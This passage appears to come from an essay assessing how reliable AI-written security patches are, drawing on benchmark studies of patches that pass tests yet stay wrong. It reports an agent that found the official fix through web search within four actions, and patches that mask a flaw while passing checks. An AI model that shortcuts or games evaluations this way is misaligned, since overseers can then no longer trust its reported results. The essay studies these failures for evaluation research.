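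Another of their experiments suggests that a check loses value once the patch's author has seen it. For the 62 Go bugs, the attack was a short, readable program. Showing it to Sonnet 4.0 raised the share of patches that stopped the attack from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Among patches that stopped the attack, the share that failed the developers' tests rose from about 40% to about 49%. These are single runs on a modest number of bugs, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, they are a reason to withhold some attacks from whoever writes the countermeasure, whether a person or an AI model.

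### How reliable the known answers are

In all three studies, the graders had an account of the flaw from people who already understood it, which a defender lacks. These accounts can be faulty too. The fix for Copy Fail had a bug in it. Some of *PatchEval*'s tests rejected valid patches because they accepted only a particular way of repairing a flaw, until its maintainers rewrote them in July 2026. Le and colleagues warn that some of their developers' tests may be too narrow in the same way.

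Experts also disagree about individual patches. In a trial described in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (2025), three people judged 115 patches for 48 known bugs and were unanimous on only 70.4% of the patches. An AI judge used a list of criteria that two experts had revised for each bug. It agreed fairly well with the people where they were unanimous. Of the patches it approved, 80% were valid. But the experts could revise those criteria only because they knew what was wrong with the program.

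These studies also don't show whether people would have done better. Ottenheimer finds two human fixes in the August paper that anyone has checked. Both were faulty at first, but two cases are too few to give a rate. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is better designed for this comparison, although it concerns ordinary software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had maintainers review both AI patches that had passed automatic tests and the original human patches, which shows how often the same reviewers reject a person's work.

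### What the results suggest about a flaw nobody understands

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the experts could reject 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches because the organisers had inserted the flaws and knew their causes. In the first hours of a new attack, a defender with 53 such patches for 53 new flaws would know only that they had all passed the checks. If the new flaws were no harder than those in the challenge, the defender could expect about 20 of the patches to be wrong but could not tell which.

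1Password's comparison of good and bad guidance is probably the closest of these experiments to a real emergency. Engineers who misunderstand an attack will confidently give an AI model wrong directions, and the success rate with wrong directions was 15%. The same engineers would also choose the tests, which could reflect the same misunderstanding.

A defender facing a new flaw would not have all of the Northwestern results. The tests in the last column of the table don't exist until someone has repaired the flaw properly, so he would know only that the patch came from a system that stops the crash nine times in ten and nearly always passes the old tests. He would not know about the 61%. Scores on old flaws can also be inflated because the official fix is already online, which isn't true of a new flaw. When Le and colleagues left an agent's web search switched on, it found the official fix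 within its first four actions.

The real error rate could be higher than any of these figures, because graders count only the mistakes they recognise. Before 2018, any competent reviewer would have approved a bounds check that leaked data through Spectre. Similarly, a reviewer who knew only the first four rows of the record service's table would approve A and learn about the fifth row when somebody took record 3.

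But some patches that these studies count as wrong would be good enough in an emergency. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the attack but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP patch, which does prevent the crash. A company under attack might accept losing range(9.9, '0') for a day, provided it knew what it was losing. Their objection is stronger against a patch that hides the flaw and leaves it open to another attack.

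None of these studies directly measures the rate for new threats. Researchers could measure it by saving the countermeasures that teams write in the first hours of real attacks, recording which checks each one passed, and reviewing them a year later, when the flaws are better understood.
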